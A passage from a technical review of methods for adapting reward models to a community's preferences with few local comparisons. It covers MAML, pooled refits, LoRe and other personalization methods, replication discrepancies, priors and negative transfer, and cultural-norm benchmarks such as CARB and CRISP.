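The improvement of up to 33.4% reported in the abstract matches the gap in Indonesian between MAML and training on the target comparisons alone. MAML's lead over multitask training ranges from 0.3 points in Catalan to 38 in Indonesian, where the multitask model did worse than the untrained one. Some uncertainties are also large, exceeding 6 points for both MAML and multitask training in Arabic.

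These win rates do not isolate the reward model's effect, because the MAML pipeline also meta-trains the language model during supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning. The appendix reports reward-model accuracy for Arabic, Slovak and Indonesian. Throughout adaptation, the meta-trained reward model ranked responses more accurately than one trained only on the 100 target comparisons. But the accuracy curves don't include the multitask reward model, so they cannot show whether meta-learning produced a better reward model than pooled training did. In Slovak, the more accurate reward model made almost no difference to the win rate.

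In the DPO experiments, the small model's lead over multitask training was under 1 point in French and Catalan and 8 to 21 points in five non-Romance languages. With the 7.1-billion-parameter model, tested on French, Catalan and Romanian, the lead was 1.4 to 4.6 points.

### More data, and different source languages

Lin and colleagues repeated the DPO experiments with thousands of target comparisons. The table averages the win rates for French, Catalan and Romanian.

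| Model | Target comparisons | MAML | Multitask | Target comparisons only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 270 million | 4,000 | 75.2% | 73.5% | 63.0% |
| Gemma, 270 million | 40,000 | 79.4% | 72.0% | 64.1% |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion | 8,000 | 65.5% | 61.3% | 61.2% |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion | 40,000 | 69.0% | 71.5% | 66.9% |

On the larger model, multitask training overtakes MAML at 40,000 comparisons, leading by 2.3 to 2.9 points in each of the three languages. Lin and colleagues expected the benefit of meta-training to fade once the target data exceeded the meta-training data. That would explain why the methods converge, but not why multitask training pulls ahead. A likelier reason is that MAML tuned the starting point for two inner steps, which need not make it a good start for the 2,000 steps used to adapt on 40,000 comparisons.

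The small model's results at 40,000 are less trustworthy. Ten times as much data lowered the multitask average slightly, and in French it also lowered the win rate of the model trained only on target comparisons, from 56.2% to 54.0%. More data from the same source should not make a well-tuned model worse, so poor training settings may have lowered these baselines' scores.

The reward-model pipeline gave mixed results with more data. With both 12,000 and 40,000 comparisons, MAML on the small model beat multitask training in Catalan and Romanian but lost to it in French. For the larger model, the reward-model results compare MAML only with training on the target data.

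Another experiment varied the source languages. The researchers adapted the larger model to French, with DPO and 100 comparisons, after meta-training on one of three groups:

- Romanian, Catalan, Italian and Spanish
- Vietnamese, Indonesian, Arabic and Hindi
- Chinese, Bengali, Malayalam and Kannada

The win rates overlapped within their standard errors, and the group with Vietnamese and Arabic had the highest average. Using two Romance languages instead of four made only a small difference. But the preferences came from ChatGPT in every group, so the choice of languages could not change whose preferences the model learned. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a team can learn a useful prior from any set of communities. Real source communities can have preferences that the target community rejects, and a prior learned from them can then slow the adaptation. Lin and colleagues warn that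 their method may carry over biases and norms from the source languages and doesn't guarantee alignment with a particular community.

### What the convergence proof assumes

Lin and colleagues also prove that MAML's reward training ends close to the best possible starting point. They assume that rewards are linear in fixed features of length at most 1, with weights of length at most B. They also assume that each language's comparisons vary in every direction of feature space, with an average squared difference of at least ν, and that the loss gradients differ between languages by no more than a set amount.

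The proof works only if the inner learning rate is below about ν/(16(1 + e^(2B))). With 4,096 features, ν cannot exceed 4/4,096, or about 0.001, because the total squared difference across all directions is at most 4. If rewards can differ by up to 6, B is 3 and the learning rate must be below about 0.00000015. At that rate, the inner loop changes almost nothing, so MAML's starting point is nearly identical to that of pooled training.

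A separate analysis compares MAML with multitask training for DPO. The difference between them is proportional to the inner learning rate, and its sign depends on how the languages' best parameters are arranged, so theory alone does not favour MAML. The paper also derives a larger advantage for MAML over training on the target language alone, but acknowledges that any training on other languages would give this advantage. That result compares upper bounds on how far each starting point is from the target's best parameters. A looser upper bound doesn't prove that a method starts further away, so the claimed saving in training steps is not guaranteed.

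### When pooled training is enough

Pooled training and MAML give nearly the same starting point if the inner steps are small or the communities' losses have similar curvature. They also give nearly the same adapted model if the communities have very similar preferences, or if the target community supplies enough comparisons that the starting point matters little. The small gain on PRISM over the pooled refit and the close results in French and Catalan are consistent with this.

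Pooled training does worse when a few source communities supply most of the comparisons, because those communities dominate the shared head. The team can fix this without meta-learning by dividing each community's loss by its number of comparisons, as LoRe does for users. A learned prior is worth using only if it outperforms a pooled head trained this way and then refit on the local comparisons with a penalty.

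A team with four or five source communities can learn little more than the centre of the prior and perhaps one overall width. If it has several dozen, it can also try to learn a few directions in which communities differ. It should test the adaptation on held-out communities, as when choosing the size of a reward basis, and keep the learned prior only if it lowers the log-loss. The extra computing time is modest. Lin and colleagues meta-trained a 7.1-billion-parameter reward model in ten hours on one GPU, compared with eight hours for the multitask version.

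## How much local data each method needs

Cai and colleagues tested the main adaptation methods on the same people. Most of the methods predicted newcomers' choices about as well as a pooled refit that did not use the newcomers' own comparisons.

### The methods on the same people

Most methods in this rerun used the same frozen features. Cai and colleagues averaged the results over 20 random divisions of people into source users and newcomers. For adaptation, each new PRISM participant supplied about three conversations, and each new TL;DR worker supplied 50 comparisons. The table gives the average accuracy on newcomers, which had standard deviations of 0.4 to 1.3 points across the divisions.

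| Method | PRISM | TL;DR, 2,000 source comparisons | TL;DR, 3,000 source comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model unchanged | 59.5% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| Pooled refit | 64.2% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| Group Preference Optimization (GPO) | 64.2% | 68.0% | 68.6% |
| VPL | 64.0% | 67.7% | 67.9% |
| PAL | 61.4% | 65.9% | 66.7% |
| LoRe | 63.1% | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | 64.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
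| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9% | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer features | 65.2% | 69.6% | 69.8% |

SynthesizeMe, by Ryan and colleagues, adapts a reward model by adding a short description of a person and some of their comparisons to its prompt. A language model guesses why the person made each choice, keeps the guesses that led it to the right prediction, and writes the description from them.

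Refitting one head for everyone accounts for most of the improvement. On PRISM, it added 4.7 points to the source model, and the best adapted model on the same features added another 0.7. On TL;DR, with 2,000 source comparisons, refitting added 5.2 points and the best adapted model another 1.2.

The last row doesn't belong in that comparison, because it uses a newer feature extractor that is a better reward model even without adaptation. Unadapted, that extractor scored 60.1% on PRISM and 64.5% on TL;DR. Meta Reward Modeling added 5.1 points on each dataset, less than it added to the older extractor. Cai and colleagues report a 1.1% relative improvement over the best baseline on new PRISM participants, but that figure uses the newer features. With the older features, the improvement is 0.6%, and they mark only the newer version's improvements as statistically significant. They don't report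 a pooled refit on the newer features, the baseline that would show what adaptation adds there.

### LoRe's 71% and 63%

Bose and colleagues reported 71.0% for LoRe on new PRISM participants, eight points above the rerun. The two studies agree closely on some methods and not at all on others:

| Method | Source participants, original | Source participants, rerun | New participants, original | New participants, rerun |
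|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model unchanged | 58.8% | 59.5% | 57.3% | 59.5% |
| Pooled refit | 64.0% | 64.3% | 61.0% | 64.2% |
| VPL | 64.6% | 64.6% | 58.2% | 64.0% |
| PAL | 70.8% | 61.7% | 59.0% | 61.4% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 63.0% | 71.0% | 63.1% |

The results differ for source participants as well as for LoRe on newcomers. For source participants, the pooled refit and VPL score almost the same in both sets of results, but PAL and LoRe, the two methods that learn separate weights for each source user, score eight or nine points higher in the original.

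Several differences between the studies could contribute:

- The inputs differ. Averaged over both groups of TL;DR workers, the unchanged source model scored 56.8% in the original and 62.6% in the rerun. Both studies appear to use the same reward model and the same 40 workers, and an unchanged model has no training settings to get wrong. The test pairs, the formatting of the text or the release of the model must have been different.
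- The groups of participants may differ. Bose and colleagues report averages over 20 random splits, yet their unchanged source model scored 1.5 points higher on PRISM's source participants than on new ones. Regrouping people each time should nearly remove such a gap, and in the rerun it is zero. As on TL;DR, the original's repeats may have kept the same two groups of people and varied only the comparisons.
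- The pooled baseline was weaker in the original. On TL;DR, an extra 1,000 source comparisons improved it by 4.3 points there and by 0.4 points in the rerun, where it had already reached 67.8% with 2,000. That supports the suspicion that LoRe's larger lead came from a badly fitted baseline.
- The effort spent on tuning differs. Bose and colleagues cross-validated the number of functions in LoRe and prototypes in PAL, but otherwise ran PAL and VPL with their published settings on datasets those settings were not chosen for.

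Ryan and colleagues also found the pooled model hard to beat in another comparison on PRISM, which left out LoRe. With 8-billion-parameter models, a pooled adapter scored 64.3%, VPL 58.2%, GPO 56.5% and PAL 54.2%. The comparison was uneven because the pooled adapter trained on unfiltered data, including earlier comparisons from the test participants, while the other methods trained only on data from participants who passed a filter. The filter also kept only pairs on which five AI judges disagreed. Adding SynthesizeMe's descriptions to the pooled adapter lowered its accuracy to 63.1%, a change within the margin of error.

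Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) came closest to a third replication in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, where they retrained LoRe, PAL, VPL and a pooled model on PRISM, TL;DR and PersonalLLM. But they trained an entire 0.6-billion-parameter backbone, whereas the original used frozen features from a much larger reward model, so their experiment cannot confirm or refute the 71.0%. Lee, Kweon and colleagues, Bose and colleagues, and Cai and colleagues each report that their own method beats every baseline.

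Two studies can use the same name for a method but test different things. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) replaces PAL's separately fitted user weights with a network that predicts them, so PAL can score people without fitting anything. In *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), GPO with backbones of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters scored between 50% and 57% on simulated users. On PersonalLLM it performed close to chance, though it matched the pooled refit in the rerun by Cai and colleagues.

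The rerun doesn't prove that the 71.0% was a mistake, and differences of a point are too small to rank the methods. Someone would have to run both teams' code on the same published list of pairs to settle this. Until then, the ten-point gain over the pooled refit is unreplicated, and it is safer to expect a gain of around one point for an individual with up to 50 comparisons.

The expectation could be too low for a community. Newcomers in these tests are drawn at random from the same pool as the source users, so a model fitted on the pool suits them on average. The members of a mosque or a university department are not drawn at random, and if they differ from the source users in the same direction, local comparisons can correct an error they all share.

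### What more comparisons add

Published learning curves mostly stop well short of 300 comparisons. Reward Features, Barreto and colleagues' method, made most of its gains on synthetic users within the first 30 comparisons. Results from real people conflict on which methods benefit from more data. Bose and colleagues found that LoRe improved steadily with more examples while VPL and PAL hardly changed. In the rerun by Cai and colleagues, every method improved, but LoRe made noticeable gains only with the larger numbers of examples. VPL and GPO did better than LoRe at every number tested.

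Ryan and colleagues tested SynthesizeMe on users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, with 2 to 15 comparisons per person. Accuracy rose by about 0.8 percentage points for each additional comparison. But accuracy at each number of comparisons was measured only on users who had supplied at least that many, so the group of users changes as the number rises. Accuracy also can't keep rising at that rate for long, since a model starting at 60% would reach 100% after 50 more comparisons.

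The best evidence on adapting with thousands of comparisons comes from a new task rather than a new community. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) built a reward model that reads two responses together and predicts which is better. They first trained it to write pairs of responses, which needs no human judgements, and then to predict choices in 400,000 general comparisons. After fine-tuning on 3,000 comparisons of summaries, it scored 75.6%. A model trained on all 92,000 available comparisons, about thirty times as many, scored 2.2 points higher, at 77.8%.

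Wang and colleagues also say that 1,000 comparisons are enough for a high-quality model, and that the pattern holds for judging harmlessness. They show those results only as curves, without numbers. The general data included summarisation material, so the model may not have been new to the task when fine-tuning began. The summaries came from the dataset whose workers Stiennon and colleagues had trained to agree, so the labels were probably cleaner than a community's would be.

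A smaller experiment in the same paper is more useful to a team with few labels. It used 5,000 labelled summary comparisons throughout and varied the 100,000 unlabelled response pairs in the first stage. Accuracy was 56.5% without the first stage, 67.4% when the pairs contained no summaries, 71.6% when they were a general mix, and 74.7% when they were all summaries. A team could generate responses to its members' typical prompts and train on them before collecting many judgements. This would adapt the backbone to the community's topics, but it wouldn't teach the model which responses members prefer.

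### Effective dimension

A head with 4,096 weights can need no more data than a reward basis with ten. What matters is how far the comparisons can move the weights, and a penalty holds most of them almost still. Adding up the penalised head's shrinkage fractions, one for each direction j with information I_j, gives the effective dimension:

d_eff = Σ_j I_j / (I_j + λ).

A weight that can move freely counts as 1, and a frozen weight counts as 0. With no penalty, the sum of these counts is the number of weights the data can determine.

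When d weights are fitted without a penalty to n independent comparisons, and n is well above d, noise in the weights raises the log-loss on a new comparison by about d/(2n). For a penalised fit, replacing d with d_eff slightly overestimates this increase. The table applies this estimate to the example head with 4,096 scaled features and λ = 4,096. It assumes that choices are nearly even and that the variance along the j-th direction is proportional to 1/j².

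| Comparisons | Effective dimension | Added log-loss from noise |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.2 | 0.056 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 0.028 |
| 300 | 10 | 0.017 |
| 1,000 | 19 | 0.009 |
| 3,000 | 33 | 0.006 |

With 300 comparisons, noise causes as much error in this head as in ten unpenalised basis weights. But the head learns along the directions in which responses vary most, while the basis learns along directions in which source users disagreed. If the community differs in a subtle way, such as following a religious rule that few responses touch, the head will barely learn the difference, while a basis that happens to contain it will adapt quickly.

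Fitting local weights helps only if the source model's avoidable error is larger than the error added by estimating those weights. On the business-plan pair, the source model's log-loss in the near community is 0.038 above the best possible. If that were typical of all pairs, fitting ten free weights would start to reduce log-loss after about 130 independent comparisons. In the far community, the avoidable loss is 0.69, so even a very noisy correction would help. The number of comparisons a method needs therefore depends on how far the community is from the source, because a closer community has less to gain.

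The same reasoning explains why adapters can work. Early stopping limits the corresponding fractions, and their total can't exceed the number of comparisons, even with 22 million trainable weights. The total can still come close to 300, in which case the adapter has memorised the data. Meta Reward Modeling fits only two weights in one tiny step, so its effective dimension on PRISM is probably close to zero.

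A team can calculate the head's effective dimension before anyone has judged a pair. The calculation needs only the feature differences, the source model's estimate of how contested each pair is, and a candidate penalty λ. But effective dimension doesn't measure the error introduced when the penalty shrinks a real difference, so the team should still choose λ by cross-validation over people.

### The evidence by method

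In table cells with two figures separated by a semicolon, the first is for PRISM and the second is for TL;DR with 2,000 source comparisons. Both come from the rerun by Cai and colleagues on the older features. "Rerun data" means about 640 PRISM participants or 20 TL;DR workers. Gains are in points of preference accuracy unless marked otherwise.

| Method | Fitted locally | Local comparisons tested | Target | Source data | Gain over source model | Gain over pooled refit |
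|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled refit | Nothing | None | Individuals | Rerun data | +4.7; +5.2 | – |
| New head, no penalty described | 1,024 weights | 10 | Synthetic individuals | 60 users | Not reported | +0.3 |
| Reward Features | 32 weights | 10 and 30 | Synthetic individuals | 60 users | Not reported | +7.9 and +14.0 |
| LoRe | 2 to 50 weights in the original | 3 conversations; 50 | Individuals | Rerun data | +3.6; +6.0 | −1.1; +0.8 |
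| PAL | A weight per prototype | 3 conversations; 50 | Individuals | Rerun data | +1.9; +3.3 | −2.8; −1.9 |
| VPL | Nothing (inferred code) | 3 conversations; 50 | Individuals | Rerun data | +4.5; +5.1 | −0.2; −0.1 |
| GPO | Nothing (reads examples) | 3 conversations; 50 | Individuals | Rerun data | +4.7; +5.4 | 0.0; +0.2 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 2 weights | 3 conversations; 50 | Individuals | Rerun data | +5.4; +6.4 | +0.7; +1.2 |
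| Fine-tuning, OpenAssistant | Possibly all weights | Roughly 700 to 2,600 | Countries | None | +3.5 | Not tested |
| Fine-tuning, Tülu 3 | Probably an adapter | Roughly 700 to 2,600 | Countries | None | +0.3 | Not tested |
| MAML | Reward model | 100 | Languages, with ChatGPT's choices | Four languages | Win rate of 63% to 85% | Win rate +0.3 to +38 |
| GRAM | Reward model | 3,000 | A task | 400,000 comparisons | Shown only as a curve | Not tested |

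The country sizes are estimates based on percentages Oh and colleagues reported. In the MAML row, the pooled model also adapted to the 100 local comparisons, and the win rates include the effect of meta-training the language model. Only the country rows measure how well a reward model predicts the choices of a real group.

### Where to start

The numbers in these suggestions are training comparisons only, excluding those from people set aside for testing, and the suggestions apply when many members contribute. No study in the table tested 20, 100 or 300 comparisons from a real community, so the first three suggestions are inferences.

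With **about 20 local comparisons**, the team is better off using the pooled refit without correcting its rankings. Accuracy measured on 20 comparisons has a standard error of about 11 points, so the team couldn't tell whether a correction had helped. If the team already has a reward basis, it can start with the source users' average weights and let the local comparisons shift them slightly.

**About 100 comparisons** are enough to fit five to ten weights, on either a reward basis or the leading principal directions, with a penalty that pulls the fit towards the pooled model. Without the penalty, fitting ten weights would add about 0.05 to the log-loss, which is more than the near community stands to gain.

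**With about 300 comparisons**, the default should be the full head, fitted with a penalty centred on the pooled refit, or on the basis fit if there is one. In the example above, the loss from noise would then be less than half of what the near community could gain. An adapter is worth trying, but it should replace the head only if it does better on held-out people.

With **about 1,000 local comparisons**, a team should first try a better source model and a pooled refit, then compare a penalised head with an adapter. In the country experiments, which cover roughly this size, Tülu 3 with no local data did at least as well as OpenAssistant after plain fine-tuning. The claim that an adapter starts to help at this size is still an inference.

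**With about 3,000 comparisons**, changing the backbone becomes the more promising option. The pooled head on TL;DR gained only 0.4 points between 2,000 and 3,000 comparisons, so a linear head on those features may have little left to learn. GRAM's fine-tuned backbone came within 2.2 points of the model trained on all 92,000. Both results come from workers judging summaries by one rubric, so applying them to a community is also an inference, and the penalised head should stay among the methods compared.

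## How each method behaves when the community is far from the source

The penalties and priors that help a method learn more from 300 comparisons all assume that the community resembles the source population, or at least some source community. When that assumption is wrong, they limit how much the method corrects the model. The harm depends on how the community differs and on which part of the model the method can change.

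| Method | Change of weights | Reversal | Missing feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised head | Learns it | Learns it late | Cannot learn it |
| Adapter | Learns it, but overfits more easily | Learns it if training runs long enough | Can learn it if an earlier layer carries the information |
| Reward basis | Learns it quickly if some mix fits | Needs a basis function with the reversed taste, or signed weights | Cannot learn it from frozen features |
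| Latent code | Infers it if similar people were among the source users | Often misjudges it | Cannot learn it from frozen embeddings |
| Meta-learned prior | Speeds up learning | Slows down learning | Has the limits of the head or adapter it is combined with |

### When the weights keep their signs

A prior helps a great deal in the near community, whose weight on directness is 0.5, compared with the source's 0.8. Most pairs differ less in directness than the two answers about the business plan do, so suppose each comparison provides 0.25 units of information about this weight. Twenty comparisons then provide 5 units, so an estimate without a prior has a mean squared error of 1/5, or 0.20.

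A prior centred on 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.3 gives λ = 11.1, so the fitted weight moves 5/(5 + 11.1) = 31% of the way to the local estimate. Noise contributes 0.31² × 0.20 = 0.02 to the squared error. The fit stops short of the true weight by 0.69 × 0.3 = 0.21 on average, which adds 0.21² = 0.04. The total is 0.06, less than a third of the error without a prior.

### How long a reversal takes

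The far community's weight on directness is −0.7, five standard deviations from the centre of the same prior. The shrinkage formula gives these results:

| Comparisons | Expected weight, prior SD 0.3 | Chance that its sign is right | Expected weight, prior SD 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +0.33 | 1% | −0.45 |
| 100 | −0.24 | 96% | −0.64 |
| 300 | −0.51 | Over 99% | −0.68 |

Setting the fitted weight to zero shows when the sign turns:

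n = λ × 0.8 / (0.25 × 0.7).

The estimated weight changes sign after about 51 comparisons with the narrow prior and about 5 with the wide one. A mild dislike takes longer to detect than a strong one. If the true weight were −0.2, the sign would change only after about 178 comparisons with the narrow prior. These counts assume independent judgements. With the correlation of 0.1 used earlier, the 51 comparisons rise to about 61 if each person gives three, and to about 93 if ten people supply them all.

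Nothing in the fit shows that the estimate is wrong. After 20 comparisons, the estimated weight is 0.33 with a standard error of 0.25, so the true value is four standard errors away. A team that trusted this standard error would conclude that the community probably likes directness a little.

With the full 4,096-weight head, the outcome also depends on how much responses vary along the relevant direction. With the scaled features and penalty from the earlier example, 300 comparisons are enough to overcome a reversal of this size only if that direction accounts for at least 1.5% of the total variance. Below that threshold, the model will keep rewarding the quality the community dislikes.

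A learned covariance can spread the error to other qualities. In the earlier example, communities that cared less for directness usually cared more for formality, and this helped the near community. For the far community, 300 comparisons that test only directness would lower the weight on directness by 1.31. The covariance would then raise the weight on formality by 0.8 × 1.31, from 0.2 to about 1.25, although the true weight is 0.5.

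### When borrowed data make the fit worse

Negative transfer means that data from other populations leave a model worse off than local data alone would. For a single weight, the condition is simple. Let b be the distance between the true weight and the prior's centre, τ the prior's standard deviation, I the local information and f the fraction of the distance that the fit moves. The error with the prior is (1 − f)²b² + f²/I, and the error without it is 1/I. The prior helps whenever

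b² < 2τ² + 1/I.

With 20 comparisons, a prior with width τ = 0.3 helps if the true weight is within 0.62 of the prior's centre. With 300 comparisons, that limit falls to 0.44. At both sample sizes, the prior helps the near community, whose true weight is 0.3 from the centre, and hurts the far one, whose true weight is 1.5 away. The harm is smaller with 300 comparisons.

A whole reward model has thousands of weights, too many to fit with local data alone. Relying on the source as well may raise average accuracy while making predictions about one quality much worse. The team should therefore check for negative transfer separately for each named quality on the short list from the first measurements.

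### Adapters, bases and codes facing a reversal

An adapter also starts from the source's scores, and early stopping keeps it close to them, much as a prior would. For the far community, plain gradient descent must cover 53% of the distance before the sign on directness flips, which means ηtI, in the earlier notation, must reach about 0.76. The log-loss helps because confident mistakes produce the largest updates. But if the team chooses when to stop by the average loss over all pairs, and few pairs involve directness, training may stop before the sign flips.

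A reward basis with simplex weights cannot reverse one of the source's preferences unless at least one of its functions already reverses it, and collecting more comparisons does not change this.

How well a latent code works for a distant community depends on what the encoder learned from its source users. In a simulation by Sun and colleagues, GPT-2's accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on an unfamiliar cluster of people. Accuracy fell by only 15 points, from 93.6% to 78.3%, for a single linear-attention layer, which their impossibility theorem covers.

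Symmetry may be part of the reason. The linear layer's predictions are proportional to z̄, the average feature difference in a person's choices, so reversing all the choices reverses every prediction. If the layer predicts one person well, it predicts that person's exact opposite equally well, even if nobody like that was among the source users. GPT-2 doesn't guarantee this symmetry, although the symmetry loss in SPL is meant to train it into VPL's encoder. The guarantee only helps the far community to a limited extent, because that community dislikes directness but still values thoroughness, so it isn't the exact opposite of the source.

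The gap between familiar and unfamiliar people was smaller in Sun and colleagues' snack-choice data. It was 2.5 points with four examples, 5.4 with eight and 4.4 with sixteen, so extra examples did not close it. The study does not show how much the unfamiliar people's tastes differed from those of the familiar people.

### Do general reward models recognise local customs?

Two benchmarks bear on how often general reward models lack the features needed to judge national customs.

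*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark of 8,576 prompts in ten languages about everyday customs, values, idioms and safety. Each prompt comes with four responses, so guessing would score 25%. Strong language models wrote the correct responses from reference material about the right culture. For the wrong responses, the researchers gave models material about another culture.

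The best scalar reward model picked the correct response out of four 73.0% of the time. The best generative one, a language model prompted to act as a judge, reached 76.5%. If comparisons with each wrong response were independent, 73% would correspond to about 90% accuracy on pairs. These models therefore carry a good deal of information about large, well-documented cultures. They did best on safety and worst on values, where the prompts came from the World Values Survey.

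The researchers also edited responses to find out what the scores depended on. For the stronger models, changing the custom itself had the largest effect. The weaker models' scores were more sensitive to rephrasing, a change of language or the removal of the culture's name. A correction fitted to a weak model's features could therefore easily learn to reward the community's name or language.

Retraining an existing 7-billion-parameter judge model on preference data that included cultural material raised its score on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB from 54.6% to 75.5%. The researchers' new method, which trains a judge to write cultural criteria before it decides, reached 78.8% with the same data and a model of similar size. Most of the gain over the original judge therefore came without the new method. Some of the training data came from the researchers themselves, so it may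 have resembled the benchmark.

CARB measures knowledge of what reference works say about a culture, which can differ from what members of that culture prefer. Its annotators were students who checked the responses against those sources. The paper's main text reports over 80% agreement among them, but the appendix gives 72.5% on whether the correct responses were appropriate.

Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CRISP*, set a harder test, in which the custom matters but nobody mentions it. They collected about 1,600 norms from 19 cultures and had GPT-5.5 write social situations around them. Reward models then chose the best of several responses to each situation. The researchers scored the choices on their own test set, NormCompass, and on an outside benchmark, CultureForest. These are the average scores of the chosen responses, with 16 to choose from:

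| Chosen by | NormCompass (1 to 5) | CultureForest |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 3.60 | 56.9 |
| Seven general reward models | 3.60 to 3.83 | 54.5 to 56.2 |
| CRISP, 0.6 billion parameters | 3.87 | 58.9 |
| CRISP, 4 billion parameters | 3.92 | 60.2 |

On CultureForest, all seven general models chose worse than chance, and each did worse with 16 responses to choose from than with eight. A model that only lacked the relevant feature should do about as well as chance, so these results suggest that the models reward something that tends to accompany inappropriate answers. The effect also depends on which model generated the responses. All seven models beat chance when choosing from eight Qwen3-8B responses, while most did worse than chance on responses from Llama 3.1 8B.

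A second experiment supports the same conclusion. For 71 situations, the researchers compared an appropriate answer with a vague one that left out the decisive action, and with an equally polite one that recommended the opposite action. General reward models could often tell the appropriate answer from the vague one but were considerably less reliable at telling it from the opposite one. At a German workplace farewell, for example, the custom is to open a gift in front of the givers, but the general models preferred a warm answer that advised opening it later in private. The models may well represent the difference between opening the gift immediately and waiting, but reward the wrong choice.

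CRISP's advantage on NormCompass comes partly from the use of GPT-5.6 Sol to write and filter the 71 triplets, score the training responses and grade the test. CultureForest uses a different grader, so the 3.3-point gain there is better evidence. Two human annotators, who were shown the norm, agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol on 100 responses about as well as they agreed with each other. This shows that the grader applies norms consistently, but not that people in those countries hold them.

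### When to change the backbone

Yuan and colleagues started from general language models and trained every parameter, and Zhang and colleagues trained generative judges. Neither study refitted a head on a general reward model's frozen features. The failures on CultureForest could therefore come from missing features or from badly weighted ones, and refitting the head alone might have worked.

With 300 comparisons, a community can detect that the reward model lacks a feature more easily than it can train the model to represent that feature. If lending comes up in 5% of prompts, about 15 of the comparisons will concern it. Suppose the model scores those pairs as near-ties, but members choose the answer that respects the religious rule in at least 13 of the 15. Random choices would produce this result only 0.4% of the time. But 15 comparisons are far too few to train an adapter with 22 million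 weights.

If the probe described for the reward head fails on the final features, the team can try it on earlier layers. If it succeeds on one of them, that layer contains information an adapter can use, and the generated pairs used for the probe can also help train the adapter. If the probe fails on every layer, the backbone probably needs a lot of new training data.

CRISP's training set has 3,521 situations, an average of 185 per culture. Each situation yields up to eight pairs, so the average is at most about 1,500 pairs per culture. All the cultures shared one model, which received the culture's name along with the situation. A team could generate similar data from a community's written rules and keep the members' own comparisons for testing. However, the model would learn the written rules as another language model interprets them, including rules that members ignore or dispute. Yuan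 and colleagues warn that their norms may oversimplify varied practices.

### Distance in language and distance in values

Lin and colleagues concluded that the linguistic distance between the source and target languages did not significantly affect adaptation. However, ChatGPT supplied the rankings in every language, so their experiment varied only grammar, vocabulary and script. Their Arabic and French datasets, for example, reflect similar values even though the languages are very different.

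Even for languages, the conclusion rests on a single target, French. MAML's lead over pooled training is larger in the non-Romance languages, which suggests that relatedness may still affect which method is worth using.

Lin and colleagues note that their theoretical bound has no term for linguistic distance. However, it includes the variance of the loss gradients across languages, which increases when values differ. If two communities judge the same pairs and one likes directness while the other dislikes it, their gradients for the directness weight point in opposite directions. In the one-weight approximation, where every community's loss has curvature h, the standard deviation of the gradients is h times the standard deviation of the communities' best weights. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect that differences in values are harmless. The analysis also assumes that languages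 come from a common distribution, and a community five standard deviations from the average is not a typical draw.

A direct test would hold the language fixed and vary the preferences. For example, researchers could take French comparisons, relabel the target community's choices to favor shorter answers, and adapt from sources that favor longer ones. Repeating this with sources that favor shorter answers would show how much a conflict in values hurts adaptation at each amount of local data.

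### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is a wider prior. Another is a heavy-tailed prior, which treats most communities as close to the source but allows for a few that are very different. A Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.3 replaces the squared penalty on a weight with

2 ln(1 + (w − w_source)² / 0.27).

The pull towards the source grows at first, as it does with a Gaussian, but weakens once the weight is more than about 0.5 away. These are the approximate mean squared errors for the weight on directness, taking the most probable weight as the estimate:

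| Prior | Near community, 20 comparisons | Far community, 20 comparisons | Far community, 100 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Gaussian, SD 0.3 | 0.06 | 1.09 | 0.23 |
| Gaussian, SD 1 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Heavy-tailed, scale 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.06 |

The wide Gaussian loses more than half of the benefit for the near community. The heavy-tailed prior keeps nearly all of it, and for the far community the sign flips after about 20 comparisons instead of 51. Its penalty isn't convex, so the fit can have more than one local optimum, and the team should run it from several starting points. The prior works best on named qualities or leading principal directions, because in the raw head a dislike of directness may be spread over hundreds of weights, each moving too little for the prior's pull to weaken.

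A mixture of priors helps if some source communities already have the reversed taste. Suppose 90% of the prior is centred on 0.8 and 10% on −0.8, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the local estimate is −0.7, ten comparisons make the two centres about equally likely, and twenty raise the probability of the second centre to 84%. The mixture does little harm in a community near the source, where twenty comparisons with an estimate of 0.5 lower the second centre's probability to under 1%. But a team has to find source communities with the reversed taste to learn the second centre, and it will often have too few of them to estimate the spread reliably.

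Signed weights let a reward basis fit more communities than simplex weights do, with the drawbacks described earlier, and a penalised residual head added to the basis can correct some of the remaining error. In the earlier example, the source head is a Euclidean distance of 1.53 from the far community's weights in the three-feature space. The best simplex mix reduces this to 0.99 and the best signed mix to 0.82, and the residual head has to correct what remains. With few comparisons, the team should expect it to fix only large errors that appear in many pairs.

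Lin and colleagues also mention earlier work that reduces interference between languages by filtering out conflicting gradients during joint training. Filtering may protect the shared model, but it cannot resolve a conflict with a community whose data were not included in that training.

The team should compare at least three models on held-out community members: the unchanged source model, the corrected model, and a small model fitted only on local comparisons. The local-only model could use about ten principal directions, with a penalty that pulls its weights towards zero. If it beats the corrected model, using the source model is probably making predictions worse.

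Large reversals are the easiest to detect with held-out comparisons. Suppose directness decides a fifth of the pairs, and correcting its sign raises accuracy on those pairs from 30% to 70%, which raises overall accuracy by 8 points. With 300 independent comparisons, each scored by a model that did not train on it, the difference has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the team would very probably notice it. With 100 comparisons, the standard error is 4.4 points, and the team could easily pick the wrong model. In the near community, the candidates differ mainly in confidence, so log-loss is the better criterion and a wrong choice does much less harm.

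## Testing the corrected reward model before it is used

A team with 200 held-out comparisons cannot distinguish a correction that raises accuracy by one point from one that does nothing. It should therefore write down its acceptance test, including how large a gain it needs, before looking at any results from the held-out people.

### How precise the test is

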